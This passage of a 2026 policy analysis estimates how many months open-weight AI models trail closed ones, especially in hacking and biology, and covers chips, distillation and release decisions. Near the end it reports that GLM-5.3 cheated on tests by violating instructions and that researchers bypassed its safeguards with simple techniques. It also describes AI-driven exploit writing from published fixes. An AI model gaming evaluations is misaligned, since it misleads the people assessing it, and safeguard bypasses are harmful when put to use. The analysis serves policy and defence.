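Lags measured on the day of release are shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks 324 open models on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, and gives the release-day lag for the 23 that beat every earlier open model. The best open model as of June 2026, GLM-5.2, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, the first closed model to match its score. The smallest of the 23 lags was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

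| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Individual benchmarks | About 12 (5 to 22 by benchmark) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, averaged over scores | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, at release | 2.2 to 3.4 for two recent leaders |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tests, first model of the era | 4.8 and 6 |
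| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, best open model | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on December 3 |

Much of the variation in the lower rows comes from how the estimates define the lag. The two that use release-day lags are the lowest, as expected, and those that average over time or measure how long open models take to reach a fixed level are higher.

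### Public and private test questions

All the estimates in the table rely at least partly on benchmarks whose questions developers can see. The questions can leak into training data, or developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble them. In both cases, the model's score rises faster than its ability. If this happens more with open models than with closed ones, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

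Several people who work closely with these models think that is what happens. Epoch AI lists it as a reason its four-month figure may be too low. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) mentions repeated complaints that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was trained too heavily for benchmarks. Lambert builds open models for a living and is one of their best-known advocates, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the agent tests they chose.

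A 2026 comparison of nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are secret, gives one estimate of the size of the effect. For most of the benchmarks, it set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed it. Across about 110 usable crossings, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

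The difference is large, but secrecy may not explain all of it. The three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were all private, so if open models were simply worse at reasoning, the results would look much the same. Other problems lengthen the private lag artificially:

- OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. If that raised its models' scores, closed models crossed the thresholds too early.
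- To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.
- Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky first crossing.

The true lag could be even longer. Private benchmarks tend to set the same kinds of task as public ones, so training for the public tests helps on both, whereas everyday work is more varied. It therefore seems well established that public benchmarks understate the lag, but not by how much. Another result is consistent with a figure between the two ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's research on the subject, reports that open models were about 7 months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have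 trained for.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since early 2025

The sources contradict one another on whether the gap is shrinking. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had narrowed since January 2025 and was less than a year on prominent benchmarks. According to the yaroslavvb page, it shrank from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half. Lambert, also writing in February 2026, called it steady at about six months and thought a gap of 6 to 9 months was most likely in the future. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since on both public and private tests.

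Whether the gap appears to have narrowed depends partly on the starting point. The widest lag on the yaroslavvb page, 9.8 months, is for DeepSeek V3, which came out in late December 2024. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek published R1, its first major reasoning model, which was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. The gap has narrowed a lot if measured from V3, but may have grown if measured from R1. Raschka's release-day lags for leading open models show no steady trend in either direction: 71 days in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

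The measured gap also depends on the index. On the Intelligence Index, V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. Cloutier and colleagues, using tests from that era, scored V3 almost level with GPT-4o, from May 2024. The Intelligence Index tests old models on today's hard questions, and they get most of them wrong, so their ranking is noisy. The yaroslavvb page leaves out one small model from early 2024 because the index implausibly ranked it above every open model of the time.

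Index makers also change their tests. On September 1, 2026, Kimi K3 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Later that month, after Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the index's tests, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 44 for Kimi K3 and 53 for the newer Fable 5.1. The gap had grown to nine points, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the increase came from the new tests and how much from the better closed model.

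Easy benchmarks cause the opposite error. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when all or most models have effectively solved it, and gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Once the leading models are close to full marks, their scores can barely rise, so other models appear to catch up even if they are still just as far behind on harder problems.

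This is a particular danger for gaps measured in points. Mozilla's first report, from July 2026, put closed models ahead by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 by mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026). Mozilla announced that open models were "no longer playing catch-up", but two months later it estimated that they were 4.4 months behind. A three-point gap on tests where both sides score near the maximum is compatible with a lag of several months.

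Finally, the studies compare different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has the smallest lag on the yaroslavvb page, had no ECI score when Epoch AI made its May estimate, so it could not shorten the average lag. Epoch also leaves out leading closed models that companies have not released publicly, which makes open models look closer than they are.

The lag on public benchmarks has probably fluctuated between about two and six months since early 2025, with no trend that holds across methods. The evidence is much stronger that the lag has shrunk since 2023, when it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4.

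### From a benchmark lag to a runway

Like any capability lag, these figures don't count any warning that came before the closed model's release, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A more serious limitation is that an index averages over many skills, while a dangerous capability usually depends on one or a few. For example, a hypothetical open model could trail by one month in programming and nine months in laboratory biology, and an index that weighted the two equally might put it about five months behind. A government that planned for five months would be four months late for a danger that depends on programming and four months early for one that depends on laboratory biology.

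Real models are uneven in this way. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that open models match or nearly match closed ones in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but trail in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex agent tasks. Lambert expects them to stay closest in coding, because the training data is public and a computer can check the answers automatically. Coding is also the skill most relevant to hacking, so the general lag could overstate how long governments have to respond to new hacking capabilities. Direct tests of hacking do not support this so far. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI found 6 to 7, which are no shorter than most estimates of the general lag.

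General benchmarks are also a poor measure of misuse risk, because they do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests or how much it would help someone who lacks the expertise to check its answers. Closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), so an attacker who switched to an open model with the same score might well accomplish less. Nobody has measured the difference, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once can tolerate an unreliable model more easily than a business can.

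## Tests of dangerous capabilities in open models

A model's general lag can differ from its lag in hacking. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers at CAISI compared the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

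Even "hacking" is too broad a category for some purposes. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the scores Z.ai reported for two separate hacking skills when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, a model about two months older. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.

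As Epoch AI points out, an attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and exploit them. Someone who relies entirely on an open model therefore has to wait until it is good enough at the harder of the two. A criminal who already writes exploits doesn't have to wait as long, because they can use a model that only finds flaws. So can a defender who only wants to find and patch flaws in their own software.

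### AISI's tests of July 2026

The most detailed public study of the hacking lag is AISI's, which used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each built around a particular skill such as attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. The tasks came in four levels of difficulty:

| Who could typically solve the task | Number of tasks |
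|---|---|
| Someone technical with little security experience | 18 |
| Someone with 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. This held at all four levels, though the top level had only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The testers also ran the models on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens for each, and the open models again did about as well as the same closed ones.

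In the other kind of test, the model had to attack a simulated computer network without human help. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

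On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag was therefore five months on short tasks but more than seven on the long attack, so the headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro.

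AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model is unable to carry out the next attack or has lost track of a long plan. This matters to governments because a human criminal could take over the planning but might not be able to carry out an attack that the model can't.

The same institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The lag seems to have shortened by two or three months within a year, although outsiders cannot check the earlier results.

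Open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could buy about 45 V4-Pro attempts for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. A full run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model, though V4-Pro did not get as far. These figures are based on advertised prices, and the testers ran the open models through other hosting companies, so their actual costs may differ.

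The study's results apply only to hacking. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the results probably understate the models' ability slightly. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-run company.

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. AISI explicitly declined to predict how long open models would take to match the April models, which is the most important limit of its findings.

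### Other estimates of the hacking lag

CAISI reached its four-month figure with different tasks. It combined several hacking benchmarks into one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI reports ability in points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points better has a 91% chance. On this scale GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, the same closed model it had matched on the British short tasks. Two government laboratories reached the same result with different questions, which is good evidence that the four-month figure is not an accident of one test set.

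The scale treats hacking as a single ability, however, and so overstates how good GLM-5.2 was at building exploits. The model solved 39% of security puzzles, against 48% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by Lyptus Research, measures hacking ability by task length, much as METR does for other work. The best closed models it tested, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, could handle tasks of just over three hours. GLM-5, an earlier version of Z.ai's model, was 5.7 months behind. By coincidence, the leading models' task length has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long.

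The Lyptus study also shows that test results depend heavily on how much computing testers allow. GPT-5.3-Codex's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. If open models gained less than closed ones from a larger budget, a test with tight limits would understate the lag. The British check with 50 million tokens found no sign of such a difference, but it covered only short tasks.

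By October 2026 the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's hacking index and placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Z.ai's models are weakest at this, so one would expect a somewhat longer lag than CAISI's.

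The longest estimates come from Lbath and colleagues, whose review also covers work on real software. On twelve security benchmarks, open models usually matched closed ones after about 8 months (range 5.4 to 10). On real software, they followed the first system that could find and confirm flaws by about 10 months, and the first that could do so to an expert standard by about a year. The count starts with the first capable system, even if access to it was restricted, so it measures policy runway more closely than a comparison of public releases would. But it ends with the first documented use of an open model, and someone may have used one earlier without reporting it, so the authors treat these delays as upper bounds.

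| Source | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About 15 benchmarks, mostly exploit building | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Several | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 |
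| Lbath and colleagues | Several | Finding flaws in real software | About 10 or more |

The lag tends to grow as the test gets closer to a real attack, which is mildly reassuring for governments. But evaluators usually test a model with simple supporting software. Aspen Digital describes work by the security engineer Niels Provos suggesting that a good harness (the software that directs a model and gives it tools) can make frontier-level hacking possible without a frontier model. A determined group could build such a harness, and the practical lag would then be shorter than these tests show.

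### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two open models released after the British study partly answer the question it left open. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend for hacking ability. If open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026. The two governments tested it together, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best closed models:

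| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not stated as one figure |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target (of 41) | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs. The best closed models did so in six or seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of 1% or 40%. An attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to work, but failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

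In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2. On one set of challenges, GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none, and Kimi K3 did clearly better. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

GLM-5.3 followed a month later and was a much bigger step. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview and well above the 41% for GPT-5.5. Different testers may have run the benchmark differently, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. Japan's AI Safety Institute also saw a large jump, finding GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic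 researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), puts the model in the same class as Mythos Preview for building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has long argued for caution about such models, but it also has a commercial reason not to tell customers that a free model can do what its own restricted one does.

Lbath and colleagues count four months between Anthropic's partners getting Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Open models therefore took four months to nearly repeat Mythos Preview's jump in exploit building, while the trend suggested they would take about a year. According to CNA, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks.

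Epoch AI's index rates GLM-5.3 lower, putting it six to seven months behind closed models. That makes it level with those of January and February, which came before the April jump. This is compatible with the ExploitBench result if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at the particular kind of exploit that ExploitBench tests. Governments should not assume that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at everything, but they also have no reason to expect that open models will take a year to catch up after the next jump.

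A model can also get a misleadingly high score by breaking the rules of a test. Irregular evaluated GLM-5.3 and found that it had successes in multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Testers have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as evidence of skill.

Safeguards gave governments little extra time in any of these cases. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. Z.ai promised several layers of protection for GLM-5.3, including monitoring and a programme that limits the most sensitive functions to verified users. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed on Anthropic's protected models.

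### Published fixes and defenders' time

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack a major web browser through flaws that the maker had fixed in the browser's public code but had not yet sent to users as an update. The model succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, says that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop. The same approach failed against another leading browser even after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

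Less than five months earlier, Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) had reported a similar skill in a closed model. By June, Mythos Preview had produced eight working exploits from 18 published fixes to one part of a browser. GLM-5.3, the open model, had a harder task in one respect, because it had to get as far as reading files on the victim's computer. It had been available since August, so people could have used it this way for weeks before anyone published a warning.

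The policy runway for a hacking capability ends when a good enough open model appears. After that, defenders have to plan for a much shorter race each time a fix is published, between attackers writing an exploit and users receiving the update. In Anthropic's tests, the first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix, and users would not receive the update for another 18 days. Even if an open model needed the full 48 hours, a user who installed every update on the day it arrived would be exposed for about 16 days.

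Users cannot remove those 16 days by updating faster, because they have nothing to install. Only the software maker can, by releasing the update as soon as the fix is public or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready. Keeping it private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally review one another's changes in public. Many organisations then add their own delay by testing updates before installing them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, unlike a hospital.

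Criminals have started to work this way. In November 2026, Google described a system that compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites still running the old version, all without human approval. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the system used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers.

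### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biology, and none of it gives a reliable estimate of the lag. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how willing GLM-5.2 is to help but not how useful its answers are.

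General science exams come closer to measuring knowledge. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, and the closed models CAISI compared it with scored 91% to 96%. On harder problems at the level of science olympiads, it scored about 75% and the closed models scored 79% to 83%. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so some of these differences are barely detectable. The results are only weak evidence that there is almost no lag in biology, because the easier exam is close to saturated and a model can do well in an exam and still give poor advice to someone whose experiment has just failed.

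OpenAI ran a more thorough test in 2025, before it released its open model gpt-oss that August. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and compared it with closed models. The retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed model OpenAI had released in April, and OpenAI judged that it added little to what other open models could already do in biology. These models are now far out of date, but the method is still the right one for open weights because it measures what a model could do after an attacker retrains it, whereas CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place.

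Biology is harder to track than hacking because checking a laboratory procedure takes trained people, equipment and often weeks, whereas a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Publishing the test questions could also be dangerous, which is presumably why CAISI explains its hacking benchmarks at length and its biological one in two sentences. A useful estimate of the lag in biology would require someone to run the same tests on each new closed and open model for several years. Until then, officials can only use the general estimate of roughly two to ten months. Planning on the upper end would be reckless, because defences such as vaccines take so long to develop.

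Even that borrowed figure is doubtful, because closed models may refuse dangerous requests. A closed model may contain more information about pathogens than any open one but refuse to discuss them. For a would-be attacker who lacks the skill to get around its safeguards, an open model that trails it by months could then be the most helpful one available.

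## What lengthens and shortens the runway

An official who plans on a lag of two to ten months is assuming that open models will keep trailing closed ones by about as much as they did in 2026. The lag could grow or shrink. Chip shortages and secrecy are holding back the companies that publish open models, while copying and cheaper computing are helping them.

### The falling cost of using a model

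Once an AI model can do something, doing it gets cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An early-2025 version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

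The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the cost of hacking fell at the early rate, an attack that cost $10,000 with the first model capable of it would cost about $1,200 six months later and $130 after a year. Open models usually catch up within that year, so by then many more people can afford the attack.

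The exact rate at which AI prices are falling is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, estimates 5- to 10-fold a year. One economist replied to Roodman and Bye that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is. People who run an open model on their own machines don't get that subsidy, so their costs may fall more slowly.

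Lower running costs mostly affect how many people can do harm with a model after its weights are published. They probably also indirectly bring the publication date forward somewhat, because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. Most of that work is running the model, so when running costs fall, a developer with a small budget can afford more practice.

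### Hardware for the largest open models

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the world's best models had been 6 to 12 months earlier. These open models were small, with no more than about 40 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may have been somewhat longer.

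The best open models no longer fit on such a card. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the card's memory. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's setup for running the model lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised AI chips used in data centres. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more for a service with many users. Mozilla described Kimi K3 as open but said most people who have the weights can't run it.

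People with less hardware can only run weaker models. In September 2026, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 40. They trailed the leading closed model by about 10 and 23 points, while the best open model of any size trailed it by only three. A lag based on the largest open models therefore understates how long individuals have to wait for an equally capable model they can run at home.

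Anyone who can rent access to a large open model does not have to wait until it can run on their own hardware. Hosting companies sell this access, which is how AISI's testers could attempt a simulated network attack for $1.19. A criminal who rents leaves a customer record and risks having the account closed, so some will prefer a weaker model that nobody can monitor. The need for hardware gives governments a little extra time against isolated amateurs, but almost none against an organised gang or a state.

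### Chips for the developers of open models

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so the runway depends partly on how many chips they can get. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then combined the result with Huawei's chip sales to estimate the site's computing capacity.

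That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. By comparison, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

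Chinese developers are not limited to one site, because they also use imported chips, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expresses confidence in that figure only to within a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China.

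The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated what a 16-fold advantage is worth. By itself it would put American models about 13 months ahead, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so it is reasonable to assume that every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing, then

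lead in months ≈ 13 × log₂(R) / 4

because it takes four doublings to get from 1 to 16. Each doubling of R adds about 3 months, and each halving removes 3.

This rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how chip policy can change the runway. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the effect of the United States selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. Each is about as fast as an H100, so the sale would roughly double China's stock, if the estimate of 2.8 million is right. The underlying lead would shrink from 13 months to about 10. Tighter controls would lengthen the lead. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases after Washington restricted the renting of chips in other Asian countries. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if defences against copying also hold.

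Loosening the controls could change the runway within a year or so, but China cannot quickly make up the shortage itself. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. China's abundant electricity doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, power is of little use without advanced chips and memory.

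### Distillation and theft

China's best models are about six and a half months behind the leading models, half the lag that the difference in computing power would suggest. Copying is the usual explanation for why the lag is shorter than expected.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model may have learned to solve those problems through expensive trial and error, while the copying model starts from worked solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

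Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. It thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both. In September 2026 the company reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

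Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, calls the campaign regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain commercially if the government banned the rivals it accuses. He wrote in July that the company had published very little technical evidence. He also thinks its position is contradictory, because if its models are so dangerous that nobody should publish their equals, it ought to be able to secure its own service, and it should not sell access if it can't. Lambert accepts that Chinese developers might distil Mythos's hacking skills into an open model. He doesn't object to Anthropic defending itself, only to it asking the government for help.

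Later events support each side on one point. The September report supplied some of the evidence Lambert had asked for. But Anthropic did much of what Lambert said it should do without waiting for a new law. In October it said that its new defences, which include charging for requests that its models detect and refuse, had cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The defences might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue, and it doubts that they will work permanently.

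It is harder to estimate how much distillation contributes. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress attributes about half of the 13 months to it, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that without it the gap could almost double. By the rule of thumb above, half the gap, or 6.5 months, corresponds to a fourfold advantage in computing, so distillation would have to help China as much as quadrupling its computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reached a similar figure by looking at how much less data or how many fewer parameters distilled models need. It guessed that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold.

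Half is probably too high for distillation alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China 13 to 14 months behind without American help, but that estimate includes every advantage of following closely, not just distillation. Chinese developers can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same specialised training tasks more cheaply, and learn from researchers' blog posts and gossip. They would keep most of those advantages if distillation stopped. Epoch points out that they still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

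Models trained since October will provide a better test. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but Moonshot may have gathered its training data before the new defences took effect. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, open models released in early 2027 should trail by noticeably more.

Distillation can shorten the runway but cannot remove it, because the copier needs a stronger model to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave this as a reason for banning the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

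Theft of the weights has no such limit, because the thief gets the whole model at once and can take one that the developer has never released. If a criminal posted the stolen model online, the runway would end that day, but a foreign intelligence agency would probably keep it for itself, and other attackers would still have to wait.

### Decisions to publish or withhold

The capability of open models also depends on which companies release their models openly, and those decisions can change. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued publicly for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed. It then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect more closed releases in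 China. According to 80,000 Hours, the country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it is hard to make money from a model that anyone can have for free.

One company's decision to stop publishing may add little time, though, because the runway lasts only until another developer publishes an equally good model. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed the score of Amazon's Ergo only 27 days before Ergo's release. If Moonshot had kept its model closed, governments would have gained at most those 27 days at Ergo's level of capability. No other open model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's higher score by early December. Withholding the best open model therefore gains the most time at the highest levels of capability, where the newest dangers are likely to be.

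The leading closed developers can withhold models too, which slows imitation because rivals cannot distil a model without access to it. ChinaTalk argues that if following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for another six months, the balance between the two countries may hardly change. But withholding a model can also hide its new capabilities from governments, which normally learn about them when outsiders start using the model.

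Suppose a company finds a dangerous capability in month 0. If it released the model in month 1, an open model would match it in month 6. If it waited until month 7, the open model would arrive three months later, in month 9, because rivals would have less to copy.

| | Release in month 1 | Release in month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Open model matches it | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| Runway if the company tells the government in month 0 | 6 months | 9 months |
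| Runway if the government learns from the release | 5 months | 2 months |

Secrecy lengthens the runway by three months for a government that the company informs and shortens it by three months for one that it doesn't. The capability lag measured from release falls from five months to two, so open models appear to be catching up even though they arrive later. If rivals depended entirely on copying, the open model would not arrive until month 12, giving an informed government a year, while an uninformed one would still have five months.

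A company can also announce a capability without releasing it widely, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. This warns the public while giving distillers much less to work with. Rivals still learn that the capability is possible, which can itself help them. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even so, rivals are worse off than they would be if they could also query the model.

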